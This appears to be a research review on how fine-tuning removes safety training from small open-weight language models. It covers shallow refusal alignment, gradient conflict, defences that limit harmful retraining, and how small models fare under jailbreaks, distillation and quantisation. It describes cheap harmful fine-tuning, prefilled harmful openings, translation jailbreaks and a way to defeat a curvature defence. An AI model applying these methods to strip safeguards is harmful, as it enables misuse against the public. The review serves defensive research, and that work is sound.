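# Training small language models to resist harmful fine-tuning

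## How fine-tuning strips safeguards from small models

A small language model is one with up to about 8 billion parameters, or weights, which are the adjustable numbers that turn the text a model receives into a prediction of the text that follows. Companies and researchers publish many small models as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. People usually change them by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on their own examples, so that it answers customers in a company's style or handles a language it was weak in. Fine-tuning can also weaken or remove the model's safeguards, meaning any property trained into the weights that limits harmful use. Sometimes the trainer intends this, but it can also happen without anyone noticing.

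Researchers use "tampering" to mean any change to a model's weights or internal activations (the intermediate values it computes) that weakens its safeguards, whatever the motive. Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to remove a safeguard while keeping the model useful.

### Where the safeguards come from

Developers build a language model in stages. The longest is pretraining, in which they run the model over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the training procedure compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, then adjusts the weights to make the real one more probable. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, the model learns patterns from the data through many small corrections of this kind. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*,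 the model acquires most of its core knowledge at this stage, including any harmful knowledge in the text.

A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, and it may continue a dangerous question with an answer. Developers try to fix this with post-training, which covers everything they do to the model after pretraining. Refusal training is the part that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. The data can be simple. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le et al., 2026) describes pairs such as a question about making a bomb and a one-line apology.

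The simplest way to train on such pairs is supervised fine-tuning. For a prompt x and a target answer y of L tokens, the procedure lowers this loss:

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_L | x, y₁ … y_L₋₁)]

Each term is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the target answer, so the loss falls as the target answer becomes more likely. The formula does not depend on whether that answer is good. The same computation can therefore train a model to refuse and later train it to comply, using different data.

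Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked which is better. In refusal training, the better answer is the refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict these judgements, then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that model providers typically apply methods like these before release.

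Refusal training mostly teaches a model when to withhold an answer and does not reliably delete what the model learned in pretraining. Much of its effect is in the first few tokens of the reply. If a model never learned the dangerous material, fine-tuning that only changes how it responds cannot remove that safeguard, because the knowledge is missing.

### LoRA and the cost of retraining

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, avoids most of that cost. It leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds on top:

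W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k. The rank r is small, and the constant α scales the addition. B starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves as it did before. After training, the trainer can add the scaled product to W to get an ordinary model of the original size.

A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix holds 4,194,304 weights. At rank 16, LoRA's matrices B and A have 32,768 numbers each, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 4.2 million, or one sixty-fourth as many.

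LoRA saves memory mainly by reducing the extra numbers that training has to store. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, needs three of these for every weight it trains: the current gradient (the direction in which to adjust the weight), a running average of past gradients, and a running average of their squares. At two bytes per number, the weights of a model with 1.5 billion parameters take 3 gigabytes, and full fine-tuning adds at least 9 more, before counting the activations. If LoRA shrank every matrix as in the example above, those 9 gigabytes would fall to about 0.14.

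The cost of hardware does very little to prevent harmful fine-tuning of small models, because a gaming graphics card can be enough. In *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs*, Avinash (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmless instruction data, using a single consumer card with 8 gigabytes of memory. Peak memory use ranged from 6.2 to 8.1 gigabytes, and the three runs took between 16 and 58 minutes. This result applies to models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Avinash cautions that models with 7 or 8 billion need more memory and may not fit on such a card.

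### The 2023 study that exposed the problem

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed how little retraining it takes to strip a model's safeguards. They fine-tuned two models that had extensive safety training, Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. They sent each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, 30 in each of 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of responses that got a 5.

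| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 0.3% → 50.0% | 1.8% → 88.8% |
| 100 harmful examples | 0.3% → 80.0% | 1.8% → 91.8% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents through OpenAI's service, weakened safeguards that had been trained on thousands or millions of data points. The safeguards also failed on new requests, since none of the test instructions appeared in the fine-tuning data. A separate set of ten examples contained nothing toxic, and neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them, but fine-tuning on that set still raised the harmfulness rate to as high as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama 2.

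The bottom two rows of the table show that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when nobody intends harm. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions and answers. Training on them did far less damage than training on the harmful examples, but it still took Llama 2 from almost never complying with harmful requests to complying fully about one time in six or eight. Qi and colleagues offer two possible causes and do not choose between them. Later training may overwrite earlier training, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, or training for helpfulness may work against training for harmlessness.

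Both models are now outdated, but later work has confirmed the result many times. The broadest check on small models is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters and found at least one highly effective way to tamper with each.

Benign fine-tuning, which is further training on ordinary task data with no harmful intent or content, does not always do visible damage. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* that a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model hardly became more harmful after training on SST2, a narrow dataset for classifying sentences as positive or negative. This is only mildly reassuring, because they chose gentle training settings partly because those settings kept harmfulness down. The result may therefore owe as much to the settings as to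 the data.

### Who controls the training run

Three parties need guidance on this. The developer trains a model and releases it. The adapter fine-tunes that model for their own purpose, such as a tutoring app. The host runs a service that fine-tunes models on data customers upload, and keeps control of the training run. One company can fill two of these roles, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned its own GPT-3.5 Turbo for customers.

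A small model's safeguards can erode by accident when someone downloads it and trains it on harmless data. This person controls the run and wants the model to stay safe, so they can use nearly every defence: starting from a model whose developer hardened it in advance, choosing the data with care, adding safety examples, training gently, testing the result and repairing it. But they probably won't suspect that anything has gone wrong. Qi and colleagues imagine a chatbot for high-school students whose maker trusts the original model's safety and takes no precautions. The original model's developer can do little once the model has been downloaded. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a fix to an open-weight model works only if downstream developers choose to adopt it.

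On a fine-tuning service, the host controls the training run and the customer controls only the dataset. Some customers upload harmful examples on purpose, but Huang and colleagues think customers more often do so unknowingly, because they did not or could not filter the data they collected. Both cases are harmful fine-tuning, which means further training on data that contains harmful examples. The host can harden the model beforehand, screen the upload, change the training procedure, and check or repair the model before the customer uses it.

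The host also has to satisfy the customer. Repeating the full safety training after every job would cost too much and could undo some of the customisation the customer paid for. A useful defence therefore has to keep harmfulness low while leaving performance on the customer's task about the same as it would be without the defence. These aims can conflict. In one *Antibody* experiment, each upload contained mathematics problems and a fixed one-fifth share of harmful data, and larger uploads made the model more accurate but less safe.

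When an attacker deliberately retrains downloaded weights, the only defences are those the developer built in before release. Developers often surround a model with filters that block harmful inputs and outputs, but someone who holds the weights can switch them off, as Casper and colleagues observe. No one can recall the copies either. Defences that act during or after fine-tuning don't help, because they require the cooperation of whoever controls the run. The remaining options are the choice of pretraining data and alignment-stage defences, which are changes to safety training meant to survive later fine-tuning.

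Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the realistic goal is to make harmful retraining burdensome. They also count thousands of open-weight text models that people have already fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Safeguards need to be removed only once per model, because whoever removes them can share the result.

According to Tse and colleagues, the largest open-weight models need so much computing power that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Small models lack this barrier, as the gaming card example shows, and their refusals may be weaker to begin with. Small models also contain less knowledge, which limits what an attacker gains. How much this offsets the added risk will vary with the kind of harm.

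### How researchers measure the harm

Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The term comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. In fine-tuning studies, the attack is often the fine-tuning itself, and the test requests are written without jailbreaks.

The measured success rate of an attack depends heavily on how replies are judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight jailbreaks on three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One jailbreak, which translates the request into a little-used language, succeeded 96.0% of the time under a keyword check that counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. When a language model judged the content of the replies, the rate was 2.7%. For one of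 the three models tested, most of the replies they reviewed only translated the request back into English.

Attack success also depends on the number of attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. An attack success rate is nearly impossible to interpret without knowing the judge and the number of attempts.

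The StrongREJECT score, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, measures how fully and usefully a response complies with a harmful request. A language model judges whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. With r equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and with s and c for the two ratings, the score is:

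(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

The StrongREJECT judge scores a reply 0 if it refuses, or if it complies but offers nothing specific or convincing. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625, and only a fully specific, fully convincing reply scores 1. Souly and colleagues compared automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses, also on a scale from 0 to 1. Matching refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48 on average, while the StrongREJECT judge overstated it by 0.01.

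A model that answers half the requests perfectly and refuses the rest has an average StrongREJECT score of 0.5, but so does one that gives a half-useful answer to every request, so the average is not the percentage of requests answered. Utility, meaning performance on ordinary tasks, needs a separate test because retraining can leave a model willing to help with any request but unable to do most tasks well. Hossain and colleagues therefore report the most harmful result they can reach without losing more than a tenth of the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test.

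## What theory says about why safety training gives way

The 2023 fine-tuning study did not explain why so little retraining can undo a model's safeguards. To find the cause, some researchers have since checked which words in a model's replies safety training changes, while others have tracked where further training moves the weights. Their findings are mostly consistent. Researchers disagree mainly about whether anyone can isolate the part of a model that keeps it safe, which several defences depend on doing.

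### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that refusal training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply and leaves those of later tokens roughly as they were after pretraining. They call this shallow safety alignment.

The shortcut works because refusals nearly always start the same way. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues then took the base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training, and forced its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the base version of Google's Gemma 7B. Base models have already learned from pretraining text what usually follows an apology,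 so safety training can get most of its effect by teaching the model to open with a refusal.

To find out whether real safety training does this, they compared safety-trained models with their base versions one token at a time. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions and grows as they differ:

KL = Σ p(v) × log[p(v) / q(v)]

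The sum runs over every possible next token v, where p is the probability the safety-trained model gives v and q is the probability the base model gives it. The researchers ran both models over harmful answers to the 330 instructions and computed the divergence at each position. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so partway through a harmful answer, the safety-trained model predicts the next token much as the base model does. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time.

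Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. The example refusals people write don't start with bomb-making instructions and then break off. In RLHF, the model learns from its own replies, and once nearly all of those open with a refusal, there are hardly any harmful openings left to penalise.

Harmful fine-tuning exposes the same weakness in a response's early tokens. When researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, these tokens had the highest loss, the largest gradients and the biggest change in predictions. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

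A safeguard can look solid and then fail this quickly. Training adjusts the scores behind a model's probabilities, so its effect is easiest to measure in log-odds. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time. Its log-odds of refusing are ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. If fine-tuning lowers them by 5, to about −0.4, the model refuses 40% of the time. A model that refuses 99.99% of the time starts at about 9.2, and after the same shift it still refuses 98.5% of the time. On a test of 330 requests before fine-tuning, the first model would fail to refuse about three times and the second probably not at all, so a developer could easily miss the difference.

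The chance of a harmful answer is the chance of a harmful opening times the chance that the model continues from it. With a 60% chance of a harmful opening, the chance of a harmful answer is 60% if the model always continues, but only 3% if it changes course 95% of the time.

### Two remedies

Qi and colleagues first tried to teach the model to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. Each of their recovery examples contains a harmful request and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer come before the refusal. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples. To keep the model from changing in other ways, they also trained it on everyday instructions paired with its own original answers.

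After this training, attacks that supplied five harmful tokens succeeded 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. With forty tokens, the success rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model lost little usefulness, with its win rate against a reference model on everyday instructions falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. It also stayed safer than before under benign fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning still made it unsafe, though often less so than before.

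The arithmetic would suggest this, because harmful fine-tuning trains on whole answers, including the later tokens. If the same shift of 5 applied to the 5% chance of carrying on, that chance would rise to 89%, and the overall chance of a harmful answer would rise from 3% to 53%.

Their other remedy limits how far fine-tuning can change the early tokens. It replaces the usual loss for each token with:

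−(2/β) × log σ(β × log[p_new / p_old])

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the original model and the model in training give to the target token, and σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. The gradient is the ordinary gradient times a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as p_new rises above p_old. A larger constant β makes the weight shrink faster. Qi and colleagues set β to 2 for the second to fifth tokens, so a tenfold rise in probability cuts the weight to 0.02. They set β to 0.1 for all later tokens, where the same rise cuts the weight only to 0.89.

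Fine-tuning on harmful examples gave Llama 2 an attack success rate of 4.6% with this loss and 88.9% without it. For Gemma, the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. When Llama 2 was fine-tuned on a harmless summarisation dataset, the loss held its attack success rate to 3.2% instead of 23.4%, with little reduction in quality. The reduction was larger in mathematics, where Llama 2's accuracy reached 37.4% instead of 41.7%, although Gemma's did not fall. Like any defence that acts during fine-tuning, this one helps only companies that host fine-tuning and people who take care when adapting a model.

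### Why stock refusals may be easy to lose

If shallow alignment comes from uniform refusals, more varied refusals might last longer. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested this on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They suspected that a stock apology is an outlier among a model's replies because it has little to do with the content of the request and is unlike the model's usual language.

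In one experiment, a model was trained to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or a fixed, unrelated sentence. It learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps, so learning to refuse looked much like memorising an arbitrary string. Training on answers that explained what was wrong with the particular request produced a gradient about one-eighth the size, which suggests that the model had to change less to give them.

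They then safety-trained three base models with each kind of answer and fine-tuned them on 10,000 everyday instructions. The table shows the share of harmful test requests that drew a harmful response before and after the fine-tuning.

| Model | Stock refusals | Request-specific answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

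Request-specific answers left every model safer after the later fine-tuning, but much of the difference was already there before it began. Only Llama clearly lost less safety during that fine-tuning. Mistral lost about as much either way, and Qwen lost slightly more with the request-specific answers. By the end, all three gave harmful responses to more than half of the requests.

Recovery examples in the style of Qi and colleagues did not reliably help here. Combined with stock refusals, they made Mistral safer before everyday fine-tuning but barely changed its safety afterward, and they made Llama much less safe even before fine-tuning. Safety before fine-tuning is also a poor guide to safety afterward. A Mistral model trained with DPO gave harmful responses to 0.2% of requests before the same kind of everyday fine-tuning and 71.3% after it.

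Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a mathematical reason why narrow safety data might wear off faster. Let s be the chance, at some point in a reply, that the finished reply will be safe. In the simplest version of their theory, a small training update changes s in proportion to:

s(1 − s) × [Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)pᵢ − s Σaᵢ² + (1 − s) Σbᵢ²]

For each possible next token i, aᵢ is its probability among the model's safe replies, bᵢ its probability among the unsafe ones, and pᵢ its probability in the training data. The first sum is the driving force, which is the pull of the new data towards safe or unsafe replies. The other two terms make up the rebound force, which arises because training raises the probability of new answers by lowering the probability of the model's current ones.

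The rebound depends on how concentrated the model's replies are. If every safe reply starts with the same token, Σaᵢ² is 1. With ten equally likely openings it is 0.1, so a model that is almost always safe gets pushed back only a tenth as hard. The factor s(1 − s) also makes change start slowly and then speed up, because it is about 0.01 when s is 99% and 0.25 when s is 50%. The attack success rates Qi and colleagues recorded fit this pattern, rising 21 points over the first two updates and 54 over the next two.

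The researchers trained models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single template to a deliberate mix of styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when the later training used only ordinary instructions. This held for both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, one of the few models of 1 to 3 billion parameters studied in this line of research.

They also found that models return to old behaviour quickly. After further training reversed a model's safety training, the model became safe again faster if the original safety training had been longer. Likewise, a model that has learned to misbehave and then been repaired can relapse after a few updates. A repaired model may therefore be less robust than the original.

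The theory covers supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and it assumes that training on one example affects other replies in a fairly stable way. The two forces are too complex to measure in a real model, so the experiments only check whether behaviour moves in the predicted direction. Still, their results, like the work on stock refusals, support writing varied refusals that respond to the request.

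### Conflict between safety and the task

A different explanation starts from the weights. Each training step moves the weights against the gradient, so that the loss falls. Let g_s be the gradient of the loss on refusal examples and g_t the gradient of the loss on a new task. A small task update of size η changes the refusal loss by about:

−η (g_s · g_t)

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative, so learning the task raises the refusal loss and makes the model less safe, whatever the task is.

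*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured these gradients in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Safety gradients were concentrated in a few directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ten strongest directions accounted for 85% of the gradient's squared size, compared with 45% for mathematics and 35% for code. Safety gradients strongly opposed gradients from harmful data. They sometimes agreed with gradients from mathematics and code, but more often conflicted with them.

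This would explain why harmless training does gradual damage. The success rate of attacks on Llama rose from 1.5% to 28.5% after five passes through a code dataset, and to 45.0% after twenty. Training on mathematics raised it less, to 7.6% and 14.5%. Longer training also weakened defences. With one based on the shallow-alignment work, the rate was 4.6% after five passes through harmful data and 26.4% after twenty.

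If safety depends on a few directions, one defence is to remove the part of each update that conflicts with them, and several algorithms do this. Zhang, Ma and colleagues prove that each step can then raise the refusal loss by at most (L/2)η² times the squared length of the update direction, where η is the step size and L is a bound on how sharply that loss curves. Halving the step size cuts the limit for each step to a quarter, so even if the run takes twice as many steps, the limit for the whole run is halved.

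*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that updates may avoid the safety directions at first, but the curvature of the task's loss then bends the path of training back into them. In its main theorem, the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so training for twice as long does sixteen times the damage. A short trial run could miss this growth because it is barely noticeable early on. However, the theorem is about a loss and does not directly predict how many harmful requests a model will answer.

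### Whether safety has directions of its own

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, question whether safety has its own place in a model's weights that could be protected. They studied five Llama and Qwen models, three of them with 1 to 3 billion parameters. For each, they subtracted the base model's weights from the safety-trained model's and identified the directions of greatest change, where safety should have shown up if it had a separate place.

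They fine-tuned the models on mathematics or on harmful answers and kept only the part of the change that lay along those directions. This made mathematics training more effective than keeping random directions did, but it also made harmful training more effective. When they removed these directions after training on a mixture of four parts mathematics to one part harmful data, harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. Any change along these directions seems to have a large effect on the model, whatever the change is for.

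A further comparison supports the same conclusion. In models that had been through their developers' usual post-training, the changes from harmful training overlapped most with those from training on mathematics. The most overlap would be expected with safety training, since harmful training undoes it and so ought to affect the same parts of a model.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because Zhang, Ma and colleagues measured gradients at single moments in training, while Ponkshe and colleagues measured the total change after it. Safety gradients can also occupy only a few directions and still share them with gradients from other tasks. They may be concentrated partly because refusals are so alike, since near-identical target answers would tend to produce similar gradients. On this reading, correcting updates during training could still help, but there is probably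 no separate block of safety weights that an adapter could freeze while training everything else.

### What the trade-off theorems prove

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses two common ways to fine-tune with safety in mind, one of which mixes in safety examples and minimises the task loss plus λ times the safety loss. Whoever fine-tunes the model usually lacks the developer's original safety data and has to use a substitute. The theorems assume that log-probabilities are bounded and that the model can represent all the target answers exactly.

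Under those assumptions, the loss of safety is at most a sum of terms that shrink as λ grows and as the substitute data gets closer to the original, in both its requests and its answers. The shortfall on the task is at most:

λ × Σ D(x) × KL(safety answers to x ‖ task answers to x)

The sum covers only the prompts x that appear in both datasets, and D(x) is how often each occurs in the safety data. When the datasets share no prompts, the sum is zero and safety need not reduce performance. This assumes the model has enough capacity to learn both behaviours perfectly, which is probably least realistic for small models.

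The other approach keeps the weights within a distance ε of the original model's. Its theorems assume that the task loss is smooth and that the safety loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, so the safety loss rises by at most L × ε. If ε allows a large enough step, the guaranteed improvement on the task depends on how steep the task loss is at the starting point.

Despite the title, these results are all upper limits on what can go wrong, so they don't prove that fine-tuning must make a model less safe. The experiments, on Llama-2-7B, used a general instruction dataset in place of real safety data and did not measure refusals. They supported the predictions about overlap and similarity, and showed that staying close to the original weights limited what the model could learn. The most useful lesson for developers is that substitute safety data works better the more it resembles the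 original, which is a reason to publish samples of the original for people who fine-tune the model.

### Limits on slowing a retrainer down

Developers of open-weight models might at least be able to slow harmful retraining. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines how far this can go and considers three ways to do it. Trapping the training in a bad solution is unreliable, because such traps are rare and training can escape them. Starting far from a harmful solution is difficult, because a pretrained model is already close to most things it could learn. The remaining option is to control the curvature of the loss.

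One sharply curved direction in the loss can slow learning in all the others. For example, if a loss has two weights, w₁ and w₂, with curvatures of 100 and 1, each training step of size η multiplies w₁ by 1 − 100η and w₂ by 1 − η. If η is above 0.02, w₁ grows without limit and training fails. If η is below 0.02, w₂ shrinks by less than 2% per step and needs at least 114 steps to fall to a tenth of its starting value. Without the steep direction, a step size of 0.5 would take four steps.

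Rosati and colleagues prove that a developer can raise a model's curvature as much as they like without changing its answers. When they did this to Llama-3.1-8B, its scores on ordinary tests barely changed, and at high enough settings every attempt to retrain it for harm wrecked the model. However, the method also blocks harmless fine-tuning. It would prevent the maker of a tutoring app from accidentally removing safeguards, but only by preventing them from adapting the model at all.

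The defence also fails against a knowledgeable attacker. The main theorems assume bounded inputs and network components that don't amplify signals too sharply. Under those conditions, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise curvature without limit, and an attacker who understands the defence can undo it by making the model larger. The resources this takes grow only in proportion to the model's size. In a test on a model with 360 million parameters, overcoming the strongest version of the defence raised memory use from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, slightly more than the gaming card in the earlier example has, and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

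The paper distinguishes safety, where nobody is trying to cause harm, from security, where somebody is. Slowing training can contribute to safety, but the paper's proof shows that it cannot guarantee security. The proof does not rule out other defences, such as keeping dangerous material out of pretraining.

Developers cannot use any of this theory to predict how much retraining would undo a particular model's safeguards. The formulas depend on quantities that nobody knows for a typical released model, such as the curvature of the safety loss or the distance to a harmful solution. The theorems can identify mechanisms and show which guarantees are impossible under stated assumptions, but developers need experiments to find out how many examples or hours of training a given safeguard withstands. Even the mechanisms have had little testing in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

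## Whether small models are easier to retrain for harm than large ones

A small model could be an easier target than a large one if it refuses fewer harmful requests at release or learns harmful behaviour from fewer examples. Once retrained, though, it might know too little to help with the most dangerous requests. Researchers have measured all three, and model size affects each differently.

### How safe small models are at release

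In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 chat models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. They put 70 harmful questions to each model, both directly and through 11 types of jailbreak, and another model judged the replies. The average attack success rate was above 40% for 61% of the models. Even without a jailbreak, 37% of the models answered more than half of the questions.

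Across the 59 models, size had almost no correlation with the average attack success rate (0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The rate differed widely between model families. It averaged 29% for the Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters and 68% for a StableLM 2 chat model with 1.6 billion.

These tests used hostile prompts rather than harmful fine-tuning, so they measure safety at release. That is a poor predictor of safety after retraining, as results for the DPO-trained Mistral model showed. Tampering tests measure the effects of retraining directly and now cover models from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

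Comparing models within a family removes some of the differences in training, so Wang and colleagues also tested two larger models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters.

| Model | Direct questions | Average, including jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 35.7% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 24.3% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 22.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 20.0% | 40.6% |
| StableLM 2, 1.6 billion | 75.7% | 68.0% |
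| StableLM 2, 12 billion | 18.6% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 21.4% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 27.1% | 39.3% |

The larger Qwen and StableLM models refused direct harmful questions more often, but jailbreaks removed much of that advantage. In the Llama pair, the smaller model was safer both on direct questions and against jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues think larger models are more vulnerable to elaborate jailbreaks partly because they are better at following elaborate instructions. The weakest models often gave irrelevant replies to such prompts, which count as failed attacks but are little evidence of how well safety training worked.

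Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, tested 13 models of up to 4 billion parameters and three of 7 or 8 billion, and concluded that safety declines as models shrink. Their figures support this only weakly. On direct harmful requests, the attack success rate averaged 20% for the seven models under 2 billion parameters and 5% for the six from 2 to 4 billion. But three models in the smaller group, TinyLlama, MobileLlama and MobiLlama, account for nearly all of that difference, and without them the group's average falls to 6%. TinyLlama answered 63.8% of direct requests, while a Llama 3.2 model of almost the same size answered 2.0%. Under jailbreaks, the smaller group was slightly safer, averaging 30% compared with 33% for the 2 to 4 billion group.

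### Why some small models start out less safe

Limited safety training is the most plausible cause, although the evidence is indirect because developers rarely publish full details of their training. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between two versions of MiniCPM, a model with 2 billion parameters. The version trained only with supervised fine-tuning answered 18.6% of direct harmful questions, while the version that also had a round of DPO answered 45.7%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the preference data rewarded helpfulness and contained too few refusals.

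They also gave extra safety training to three of the weaker models, with 500 million to 4 billion parameters. This cut the average attack success rate from 58% to 10%, though it barely helped against a jailbreak spread over several turns of conversation. Small models can evidently learn to refuse far more harmful requests than many do at release.

Distillation may also weaken the safety of small models. It trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", usually to pass on skills such as reasoning. Yi and colleagues found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, answered 47.4% of direct harmful requests, compared with 5.9% for Llama 3 8B. The choice of distillation data seems to matter a lot. Wang and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 28.9% for a DeepSeek student with 1.5 billion parameters, but 6.7% and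 1.6% for two students of the same size whose training included reasoning about safety.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They distilled three safety-trained students of 2 to 3 billion parameters on the harmless Dolly instructions. On one set of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 12.2% to 39.8% for Llama, from 11.6% to 19.6% for Gemma, and from 17.7% to 30.8% for Qwen. When the training text left out the special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, the rates rose less, to 29.8%, 14.3% and 17.8% respectively, but the students also improved less at following instructions.

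Ordinary benign fine-tuning on the same data, with the markers, also damaged the three models' safety, bringing them to 22.5%, 13.3% and 31.9%. On this test, distillation did more damage than ordinary fine-tuning to Llama and Gemma, but about the same to Qwen.

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that distillation meant to improve safety made student models less safe. The students learned from the refusals of a teacher model, against which jailbreaks succeeded only 3.1% of the time. The paper suggests that students may magnify a teacher's small weaknesses or lose some of their own safety training.

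The evidence that quantisation makes models less safe is weaker. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, commonly 4 instead of 16, so that a model fits on a phone or laptop. It can't explain the gaps between model families in the two surveys, because both surveys tested quantised copies separately. Those copies, all made from Qwen2.5 models, were about as safe as the originals or slightly safer.

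*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight models below 2 billion parameters. After human labels were used to correct for judging errors, 4-bit quantisation raised harmful compliance by a modest 2.6 percentage points on average. A keyword detector had recorded a 4.7-point fall in refusals, so part of the apparent damage came from the measurement method. The effect also varied widely between models. By the keyword measure, SmolLM2-1.7B refused 18.5 points less often, while Llama-3.2-1B hardly changed.

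Quantisation can also reduce harmful compliance. In Kaya (2026), *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% for the original. On a different test, which supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. Another 4-bit format changed neither model noticeably. When Kaya replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size, the average effect was close to zero. The direction of the change therefore seems to depend on the particular errors, so a developer who ships a quantised copy has to test that copy.

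### How quickly models learn harmful behaviour

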